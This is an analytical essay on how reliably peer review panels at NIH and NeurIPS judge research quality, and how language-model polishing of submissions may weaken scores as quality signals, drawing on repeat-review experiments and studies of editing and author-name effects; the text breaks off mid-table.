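# Can human review panels still judge quality when submissions are optimized by language models?

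## How review panels score, and what language models change in a submission

In peer review, researchers judge the work of others in their field. Agencies and foundations use it to decide which projects to fund, and journals and conferences use it to decide which papers to publish. The reviewers often work as a review panel, a group of experts who score submissions. They judge mostly from text, either a proposal for future work or a paper about completed work.

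Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, large language models (LLMs) have been able to correct, rewrite or compose the text of a submission in minutes. This matters because reviewers have always judged submissions partly by how they read. AI companies also use human judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a model to produce answers that human raters score highly. What happens to review panels may therefore help us understand those raters.

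### From submission to decision

In its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for biomedical research, describes how it reviews grant applications. At least three members of a panel write critiques of each application and give it a preliminary score, from 1 for the highest expected impact to 9 for the lowest. The panel then meets and normally discusses only the half of the applications with the best preliminary scores. After each discussion, every member scores the application, including those who wrote no critique of it.

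Panel members vote privately but can see the assigned reviewers' scores as they vote, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, an applicant guide from NIAID, the NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13. Some applications also get a percentile rank.

The relevant institute, not the panel, decides which applications to fund. Its staff read the scores and critiques, weigh them against the institute's priorities and propose a funding plan to its leadership. Institutes used to build these plans around a "payline", a cut-off in the scores. In November 2025 NIH told them to stop relying on it, and in August 2026 it proposed to hide the final scores and report only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or below. One of its reasons was that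 scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability".

NIH grants have meanwhile become harder to win. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the pseudonymous NIH reviewer DrugMonkey (2026) put the overall success rate at about 13% in fiscal 2025, down from about 20% in recent years, largely because NIH began paying for several years of a grant up front. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications for a single round, above the previous record of 33,640. To handle the volume, most panels now discuss only 30 to 35% of their applications. Those in the middle third can still be funded, but without a discussion in which a colleague might challenge the assigned reviewers' first impressions.

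Machine-learning conferences work differently and on a larger scale. NeurIPS, one of the biggest, received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), 20,518 reviewers worked under 1,663 area chairs, who worked under 199 senior area chairs.

Under the NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026), reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and their bids influence which papers they get. Each reviewer rates a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. An area chair responsible for a batch of papers reads the reviews and tells the authors which points could change the outcome. After the authors reply and the reviewers discuss the paper, the area chair recommends a decision. The area chair then goes through the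 whole batch with a senior area chair to keep standards consistent across batches.

NeurIPS has no fixed cut-off score. In 2025 its program chairs accepted some papers over the reviewers' objections because an area chair argued for them. They also rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found serious problems that the reviewers had missed. An NIH score is the average of the panel members' scores, while a NeurIPS decision depends more on one or two people who are supposed to know the paper. Still, in both systems a handful of people read the submission closely, and many later judgments build on theirs.

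### What a score is meant to measure

Some terms need fixing before the argument can go further.

- *Quality* is the worth of the research itself, as opposed to the worth of the text that describes it. (The "quality" box on the NeurIPS form holds a reviewer's opinion, which is a different thing.)
- *Presentation* is everything in a submission that can change while the research stays the same: prose, structure, tone, framing.
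- *Reliability* is how far independent reviewers or panels agree on the same submission.
- *Validity* is how far scores track quality.

Reliability does not guarantee validity. Ten reviewers who all favour confident prose will agree with one another, but they may all be wrong. Reliability is also much easier to measure, because an organiser can send the same submissions to two panels and compare the results. Researchers have made such comparisons using both NeurIPS and NIH reviews. Measuring validity requires knowing how good the research was.

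The reviewers mostly don't know that, so they use *quality signals*, visible features such as fluent prose that they take as evidence of the quality they cannot see directly. One reason is limited time. ICLR (2026), another large machine-learning conference, drew 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four each, on top of their ordinary jobs. The NeurIPS form allows for this. A reviewer can choose "fairly confident" without having checked the mathematics carefully, and reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material.

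More time would help grant reviewers only so much, because the evidence that would settle their judgments does not exist yet. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* that a paper reviewer assesses completed work, while a grant reviewer has to predict whether a multi-year project is feasible and worth the money.

Some of this reliance on presentation is official. NeurIPS reviewers rate clarity separately, and NIAID warns applicants that presentation "can make or break your application". Four experienced reviewers for a British research council, asked by Thorne and colleagues to score parts of real proposals, said that clear organisation, explicit sections and examples made a proposal easier to follow. They have reason to value this, since flaws are harder to find in a muddled text. Prose can also carry some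 information about the people who wrote it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the ability to describe a discovery precisely a "(very imperfect) proxy" for a team's care.

### Why a signal has to cost something

The standard economic explanation for why good prose would go with good research comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. A signal is informative only while it is harder for weak candidates to produce than for strong ones. Someone who has thought a project through can write a clear account of it fairly quickly, while someone who hasn't will struggle or have to do the thinking first.

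Suppose, for example, that being judged strong is worth 10 units of effort to any applicant, and that each level of polish takes a strong applicant 1 unit and a weak applicant 2. If the panel treats six levels of polish as the mark of a strong applicant, strong applicants will put in 6 units to gain something worth 10. Weak applicants would have to put in 12, so they don't bother, and the panel is right to trust polish as a sign of strength.

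Now suppose a writing tool cuts the cost per notch to 0.4 for strong applicants and 0.5 for weak ones. Six notches then cost a weak applicant only 3, so everyone reaches six and the panel can no longer use them to tell strong applicants from weak ones. The panel could keep weak applicants out again by raising the bar to 21 notches, which would cost them 10.5 each. But this would cost each strong applicant 8.4, more than before the tool existed.

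*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyzes a much fuller version, in which AI providers also choose their prices and technology. It also finds that easier imitation raises the output needed to demonstrate ability, and that the extra effort can outweigh the savings. The arithmetic leaves out a limit on how much a submission can be polished. A NeurIPS paper, for example, has only nine pages of main text. Once strong and weak applicants both reach the limit, polish no longer distinguishes them. Vaccari calls this pooling, and considers what happens when applicants can also supply "hard" evidence that AI is less able to produce for them, such as a supervised work trial. In a grant application, the closest equivalent is probably pilot data.

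The best evidence that a signal can fail this way comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal along with a price. Before LLMs, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring, since its estimated correlation with a worker's ability was 0.55. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-LLM market without the written signal, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

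Panels would probably lose less than that. The simulation removes all the information in the writing, and the employers had little else to go on, because workers' visible characteristics, such as reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. A grant panel can also examine the methods and the applicants' track record. Other hiring studies point to smaller effects. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a 4 to 9% drop in screening accuracy when applicants had access to ChatGPT. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that LLMs improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most, but that this won them no extra interviews, because the gains were concentrated in standardised passages that mattered little to recruiters.

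*When the Scaffold Stays On* cites another field experiment with a better result. A tool that corrected jobseekers' writing without generating text got more of them hired, and at higher wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired. If bad grammar had been a useful warning about those workers, employers should have regretted some of the extra hires. The effect of a writing tool therefore depends a good deal on what it does to the text.

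### Three uses of a language model

The lightest use of LLMs is to correct spelling, grammar and awkward phrases without changing the claims or their order. This most helps people who find writing hard for reasons unrelated to their research, especially those working in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues expect LLMs to reduce this disadvantage.

A second use is rewriting to fit the reviewers' criteria. An applicant can give the model the funder's scoring guide and ask for a version that addresses every heading, puts the boldest claim first and sounds more confident. This produces an *optimized submission*, a text that a person or a model has revised to score well with its reviewers. Grant consultants and colleagues have long done this for applicants who could get their help. With a model, every applicant can get this help and repeat the revision many times in an evening. The intended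 reader may also be a model. The NeurIPS handbook warns reviewers who may use its approved LLM that authors may have tuned their papers to get a favourable response from one.

The third is generating the whole submission from an idea or a sentence or two. The text may then contain plans, arguments and references that no author has thought through. Some of the resulting faults, such as invented references, are easy to catch because a reviewer can look them up. ICLR checked submissions for references to papers that do not exist, had at least three people look at each flagged submission, and rejected every paper with a confirmed case. A plausible plan that nobody has examined is harder to spot because it can read just like one that an author has thought through.

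The line between editing with AI and generating text with it is blurry in practice. In a post about its 2026 track for position papers (papers that argue for a view), NeurIPS (2026) said that the track's rules clearly allowed proofreading and light copy-editing and clearly prohibited generation, while reorganising an argument without changing its ideas fell in between. The track's chairs rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, mostly because of results from an AI-text detector, and asked for proof that authors had done their own work on another 123. Their main objection was that authors who submit generated text leave reviewers to verify it. The conference's main track lets authors write with any tool they like, as long as they take responsibility for the content.

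### A small model of what polish does to scores

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers come from no real panel. Suppose that

score = quality + 0.5 × presentation + noise

where noise stands for everything accidental, such as which reviewers a submission happens to get. Quality and presentation each have a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 1.5. Noise is unrelated to the other two.

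Let r be the correlation between quality and presentation. The covariance of the score with quality is 1 + 0.5r. The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 + 1.5 + r, or 2.75 + r, where the final r is the overlap between quality and presentation (2 × 0.5 × r). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation of score with quality, which is the panel's validity:

validity = (1 + 0.5r) / √(2.75 + r)

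If every submission has the same presentation, that term drops out, leaving only 1/√2.5. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the scores of two panels with the same taste in presentation but separate noise.

| Presentation | Calculation | Validity | Agreement of two panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes with quality (r = 0.5) | 1.25 / √3.25 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| equal for all | 1 / √2.5 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
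| unrelated to quality (r = 0) | 1 / √2.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| best for weak work (r = −0.5) | 0.75 / √2.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A tool that polishes everyone's text equally can harm or help the panel's judgment, depending on what the prose reflected before. If it reflected care, polishing destroys information, and the panel's figure falls from 0.69 (first row) to 0.63. The figure rises from 0.60 (third row) to 0.63 if the prose reflected only the author's first language, because polishing then removes a distraction. Any real field contains both kinds of author, so we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

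The bottom row is the worrying one, and it applies if people with weak projects have the most to gain from polish and use the most of it. Reviewers could avoid the problem by ignoring presentation, which would put them at 0.63 in every row, but this is difficult when they also rely on the prose to learn what the project is.

Researchers need to test whether scores track quality less well than they did before language models, and whether anyone would notice such a decline. The first test requires a measure of quality that does not come from reading the submission. For example, researchers can plant an error and see which reviewers find it, or carry out the proposed research and see how it turns out.

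Agreement between reviewers is a poor test of whether their scores are valid. In the model, two panels agree more when presentation is unrelated to quality (0.45) than when it is equal for all (0.40), although their scores are slightly less valid. A funder would also learn little about the problem from the projects it funded. If quality and scores follow bell curves and the funder takes the top 13%, the average funded project is 1.13 standard deviations better than the average application in the first row of the table, and 0.81 better in the last. That is a large loss, but the funder would still have a ranked list with clear winners at the top, and many of the better projects it turned down would never happen, so it could not compare their results.

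## How often two panels agree: the NeurIPS and NIH repeat-review experiments

NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the results show how much reviewers agreed when authors still had to write their own prose. The NIH evidence comes mostly from researchers who recruited scientists to rescore old applications.

### Two committees for the same paper

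Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs. They chose about 10% of that year's 1,678 submissions, split the reviewers at random into two committees and had both review the chosen papers. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Before seeing the results, Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%.

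Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many papers, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They gave each of 882 papers two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then divided these people at random into two committees. Neither committee knew about the other. Both accepted 99 of the papers, and they disagreed on 203, or 23.0%. The rest were rejected by both committees or withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews.

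Agreement on 77% of papers sounds good, but each committee rejects most papers, so the two can agree often without agreeing on what to accept. Suppose each committee accepts a share a of the papers and the two disagree on a share d. Every disagreement is a paper that one committee accepted and the other rejected, so on average half of the disagreements sit on each committee's accepted list. The share of that list that the other committee would have rejected is

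(d / 2) / a = 0.115 / 0.227 = 0.51

About half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. If each committee had instead accepted 22.7% of papers at random, the two would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers, or 2a(1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate. Each would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than random committees would have.

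The 2014 result was much the same. Lawrence calculates in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* that two committees choosing at random would both have accepted about 10 of the 166 papers, while the actual committees both accepted 22. A repeat review would also have changed half of the 2014 list, but so few papers were accepted that Cortes and Lawrence put the share that would have survived anywhere between 38% and 64%. There is no sign that growth made the conference's decisions less consistent.

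Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the conference had accepted fewer papers, or more.

| Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Same figure for coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (talks and highlighted papers only) | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The first row partly reflects a different task, since the chairs also considered which papers would interest a broad audience. Still, the committees' advantage over random selection shrinks as the conference becomes more selective, which is a bad sign for funders as selective as NIH.

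Two committees that reject most submissions will agree more often on rejections than on acceptances, even if they choose at random. In 2021 the second committee would have accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first rejected, and rejected 50.6% of those that the first accepted. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would give 22.7% and 77.3%. The committees beat both figures by the same proportion, so the results don't show that reviewers recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, a study of research funding applications, found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top ones, whatever the reviewers' expertise. The same arithmetic probably explains much of that difference.

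Many of the disagreements were mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one they would not mind seeing changed, and the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if these cases count as agreement. The organisers later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the responses they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own decision and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some more serious cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

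A design flaw may have slightly distorted the result. The authors knew they had two sets of reviews, and some replied carefully only to the more favourable set. The acceptance rate was 22.7% for the duplicated papers and 25.8% for the others.

### Rescoring NIH applications

The best-known NIH experiment found even less agreement. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers score 25 applications for the R01, NIH's main research grant, following NIH's own procedures. The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, which would be 1 if reviewers always agreed and 0 if the application made no difference. They estimated it at 0, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.14. They concluded that an application's outcome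 depended more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that the team found individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed from one another in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers could therefore see the same problems and give different scores.

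All 25 applications had won funding, either on the first attempt or after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that this alone could have produced the estimate of zero. If the applications are all about equally good, differences between them can explain little of the variation in scores, even when the reviewers are competent. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Erosheva and colleagues demonstrated it with 2,076 R01 applications covering the full range of scores. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 across the full set, but the estimate fell to about zero when they kept only the best-scoring 70% or a smaller top share.

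This is a good objection to applying Pier's estimate of zero to NIH review as a whole, but the demonstration probably overstates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues picked the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which hides differences that new reviewers, like Pier's, could still detect. If quality and noise are normally distributed and one panel of three selects the best 18% of applications, a new reviewer's reliability on those applications should fall from 0.34 to about 0.21, which is still above the top of Pier's confidence interval.

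A larger experiment with a wider range of applications also found low agreement. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 R01 proposals, with about 26 scientists scoring each one. NIH had funded half of them at the first attempt. The other half were the original, unsuccessful versions of projects that won funding later. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, compared with 0.61 in the real NIH scores that Erosheva and colleagues studied.

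The range was still narrower than NIH's because every project eventually won money, and this may explain part of the gap. The experiment also replaced applicants' names with invented ones, so reviewers could not rely on shared knowledge of reputations. Real panel members also know that their scores will affect a decision. The scores in Forscher's experiment and the NIH scores in Erosheva's analysis were both given before any panel discussion, so discussion cannot account for the difference.

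### Do better scores predict better research?

Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the 2014 scores predicted a paper's influence, measured by its citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, average score correlated with citations (on a logarithmic scale) at 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

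The researchers concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than at ranking strong ones. The citation data are stronger evidence for this than the committees' disagreements, but restriction of range matters here too, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores. Citations also measure a paper's influence, which can differ from its quality.

The best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers made reviewers more confident and also attracted more citations later. If so, a paper's clarity in 2014 predicted its future influence better than its overall score did. Clarity may have been a weaker guide to quality, since people may cite a clear paper simply because they can understand it.

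NIH scores have caused a sharper dispute. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They used percentile scores, in which 0 is best, and compared grants from the same panel and year, controlling for the applicants' past publications, funding, experience and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. Li and Agha concluded that reviewers had learned something from the applications that a CV could not have told them.

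They also considered whether panels were merely rewarding skill at writing proposals. When they controlled for applicants' previous NIH grants as a proxy for this skill, the results hardly changed. This is encouraging evidence that scores reflected more than presentation before language models, although past grants are a crude measure of how well someone writes.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data with percentile scores of 20 or better, because by then NIH rarely funded grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in citations. If a funder chose half of these grants by score, a grant from the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with a perfect score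 of 0, 17% produced no citations.

Both sets of findings can be true because citations vary widely from grant to grant, with an average of 291 and a standard deviation of 574 in Li and Agha's data. A 15% difference in the average is real and potentially valuable, but it doesn't help much in predicting how any single grant will do. A rough calculation from Li and Agha's unadjusted results suggests that scores also explain only about 1% of the variation in their full sample.

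Review can be useful despite such a weak relationship, because both studies include only funded grants, and this restriction of range lowers the correlation. Fang and colleagues look only at funded grants in the top fifth, and their result amounts to a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and citations. The percentile scores in their sample have a standard deviation of about 5.6, compared with about 29 for percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If citations followed the same trend across that whole range, with the same amount of variation around it, the correlation for all applications would be about 0.4.

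That figure is probably too high, because Li and Agha found that the relationship weakens as scores get worse. Nobody can check it properly without results from the rejected projects. But the figure shows how a panel could rank the full range of applications fairly well and still do little better than chance among the best. Fang and colleagues accept that scores have some predictive value over the full range. They suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% and let the funder choose among those applications at random or by its own priorities.

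### What more reviewers can fix

A funder can make scores more reliable by averaging more of them. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of n independent reviewers has reliability

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average score. If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is r = 0.3, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56, and the average of five has 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68. Averaging preserves what the reviewers have in common but partly cancels out their individual quirks. With three reviewers, the variance from those quirks falls to a third.

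The formula can also be used to compare panels of different sizes. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before authors replied. With three reviewers per committee, this implies a reliability of about 0.31 for one reviewer, close to the 0.34 for the full range of NIH applications.

It also casts doubt on a more optimistic estimate from 2014. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of three parts: a part common to all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in scores was shared judgment and half was personal opinion. But if one reviewer's reliability were 0.5, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should have had a correlation of 0.75,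 and the actual correlation was 0.55. This may be because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, so that the model counted some of the committee's own opinion as shared judgment.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, finds similar levels of agreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for the years 2013 to 2024. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review, depending on the funder, and 0.50 to 0.65 for an application's average score. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. They currently use about four or five at most. Forscher and colleagues calculated that NIH would need 12 reviewers just to reach 0.5.

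Choosing or training reviewers differently may not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer reacted to it. Subject experts disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more points to dispute.

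Close scores can also give a false impression of reliability. Of the four funders, the Dam Foundation, one of the Norwegian ones, had the closest reviewer scores for the same application, but a single review there was the least reliable. Nearly all its applications got similar scores, so small disagreements were enough to change their ranking. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers of the EU's research fellowships, and suggests that the proposals' generally high quality may be part of the reason.

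Panel discussion also creates false reassurance. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports results from mock NIH panels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Members had persuaded one another without moving any closer to other panels' judgments. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion and author replies raised the correlation between committees only from 0.575 to 0.586. Funders normally see only one panel's final scores, so they could easily mistake agreement within that panel for wider agreement among reviewers.

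### Errors that reviewers share

The Spearman–Brown formula measures only what reviewers have in common, which may include mistakes. Forscher and colleagues suggest a possible example from their own results, in which reviewers agreed most about the investigator. This may be because grants and publications are easy to count, and such a count can be reliable without being valid.

In two hypothetical panels, every reviewer has a reliability of 0.3. On the first panel, all the variation that reviewers' scores share comes from quality. On the second, half of it comes from quality and half from a shared error unrelated to quality, such as a liking for confident prose. Validity is again the correlation of scores with quality.

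| Reviewers | Reliability of both panels | Validity, no shared error | Validity, half shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Twenty reviewers with the shared error do worse than three without it. Adding reviewers to the second panel, which has the shared error, cannot raise its validity above 0.71. A repeat-review experiment would give identical results for both panels, so the funder could not use one to determine which panel it had.

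Polishing by language models could cause this kind of error, because all the reviewers read the same polished text. If the polish makes a thin project sound well planned, it can lead all of them to overrate it, and it could mislead a second committee just as easily. Scores might become more consistent as a result. Hesselberg and colleagues found that disagreement at the Norwegian funders fell by about 12% over ten years, which they suggest may be due to better matching of reviewers and better calibration. Their data include only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, so most of the decline has other causes. But if the decline continued, we could not tell from agreement figures alone whether reviewers were judging better or applications were becoming more alike.

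Shared errors are also harder for authors to escape. Lawrence concludes that inconsistent errors are better than consistent ones. One reason is that an author who had bad luck with one set of reviewers can try another. Cortes and Lawrence found 427 of the rejected 2014 papers in other publications, including leading conferences and journals. Resubmitting helps much less if every set of reviewers has the same prejudice. To detect such a prejudice, researchers have to vary the text or the name on it, keep the research the same, and see whether the scores change.

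## What sways reviewers: edited prose, famous names and planted errors

### Six hours of editing

In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had professional editors improve the prose of 30 papers without changing the research. The papers were by 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. One editor worked on each paper's structure and another on its sentences, for about six hours in all. The student then checked that the meaning had not changed.

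Thirty economists each judged ten papers, five original and five edited. None of them saw both versions of a paper or knew that some papers had been edited. They rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher overall, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Their stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from about 59%, and they thought an edited paper was 4.1 percentage points more likely to appear in a good journal. They also seemed less inclined to reject edited papers without sending them to reviewers, but that difference could be due to chance.

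A shift of 0.2 standard deviations matters most where few submissions succeed. If scores follow a bell curve and a funder funds the top 13%, a score increase of that size raises an applicant's chance of success from 13% to about 18%, provided nobody else's score rises too.

The result is also a rough check on the earlier model of panel scores, in which one standard deviation of presentation moved a score by about 0.3 standard deviations. Eighteen writing experts judged the edited papers 0.6 standard deviations better written, and dividing the 0.2 effect on scores by 0.6 gives about a third. The match is partly luck, since the weight in the model was invented and the writing experts' ratings are noisy. But prose does seem to matter about as much as it does in the model.

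Badly written papers appeared to gain the most from editing. Feld and colleagues split the papers into two halves by the writing experts' ratings of the originals. Editing raised the economists' overall rating by 0.29 standard deviations in the worse-written half and 0.12 in the better-written half, and it raised the chance of conference acceptance by 11.1 and 5.8 percentage points, respectively. This pattern is what one would expect, but with 15 papers in each half the evidence for it is weak. If editing helped both halves equally, a gap this large in the overall rating would still occur by chance about 40% of the time. The comparison also doesn't show whether weak *research* gains most from polish, the worrying case in the model, because a badly written paper can report good research.

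The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, although the researchers had asked for about eight. Journal reviewers can take far longer. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* gives averages of 109 and 117 minutes for two groups of reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. Feld and colleagues accept that their result applies best to quick decisions, such as choosing talks for a conference. But NIH panel members also make quick decisions when they vote on applications they may have only skimmed.

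Two of the three researchers worked for the editing firm, but this is a small worry because the team registered its design in advance and the economists did not know what they were comparing. The editors were also human, which is a real gap that experiments with machine-written abstracts, such as *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), address directly.

### Is a higher score a mistake?

Clearer prose may help reviewers see merit that was already there. Feld and colleagues cite an experiment in which undergraduates understood better-written abstracts better and felt more confident in their understanding. If the economists also understood the edited papers better, they may have scored them more accurately than the unedited versions.

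If editing reveals merit, it should raise the scores of strong papers and lower those of weak ones, whereas if it merely pleases the reader, it should raise both. Feld and colleagues could not test this because their only measure of the papers' quality was the economists' opinions. The average score rose, which hints that editing does more than reveal merit, since understanding papers better gives reviewers no reason by itself to like the typical paper more. It could do so if reviewers assume the worst about anything they find muddled, as some probably do.

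The economists judged the edited papers only 0.2 standard deviations better written, a third of the improvement that the writing experts saw, and their opinion of the papers as a whole rose by also 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise, but it hints that reviewers notice only part of an improvement in the prose. If so, they cannot subtract its effect from their opinion of the research.

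Editing can also change how confident a paper sounds. Feld and colleagues gave the editors a guideline that recommended familiar words, focused paragraphs and an abstract with all the expected parts. They also told the editors to remove hedges such as "fairly" and "I would argue" where the meaning did not need them. Edited papers therefore sounded somewhat more confident and were easier to read, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

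Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, did separate them, although their reviewers were language models. The researchers had another model rewrite 504 ICLR submissions in a more confident and a more cautious style, telling it to keep the scientific content the same. The AI reviewers consistently preferred the confident versions. Whether the English resembled a native speaker's had much less effect on their preferences. The cautious versions hedged unusually heavily, though, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions, so the experiment may mainly show that AI reviewers penalise heavy hedging.

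In 1980, however, Scott Armstrong varied the writing in the conclusions of four management papers, and experts rated the better-written versions lower. Four papers are too few to outweigh Feld's thirty, but readers may sometimes take difficult prose as a sign of depth.

### An equation from another paper

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that researchers there admired mathematics they did not understand. For *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the research in two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. To one of the two, chosen at random, he added a sentence that presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and its equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its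 symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

The irrelevant equation raised ratings by an average of 4.7 points out of 100, but the effect depended on the reader's training.

| Field of degree | Participants | Effect of the equation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

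Only the last two effects are statistically distinguishable from zero. Experience of reading research did not protect against the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

These were online workers who earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and 88% had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, so they are a poor stand-in for a review panel. The difference between fields still matters, because panels mix specialities. A statistician may see that a mathematical model is decorative, while a colleague from a neighbouring field may take it as a sign of rigour. Eriksson cites a similar experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to most readers but not to neuroscientists.

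If specialists are less swayed by superficial features, the extra disagreement among subject experts at the Norwegian funders looks less like a fault. A funder that chose reviewers because they agreed with each other might end up with the ones who are easier to impress.

Length may sway judgment in the same way as an equation. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study of the machine-learning conference ICML, cites a 2022 experiment at NeurIPS in which evaluators judged reviews rather than papers. They gave higher marks to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding anything useful.

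### A laureate's name and a novice's

A famous name can sway reviewers much more than good prose. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent one finance paper to reviewers for a real journal. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a 2002 Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, only Inoua's, or neither. The main comparison used 313 reviews from people who had agreed to take part before seeing any name, so Smith's fame could not affect who volunteered.

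| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
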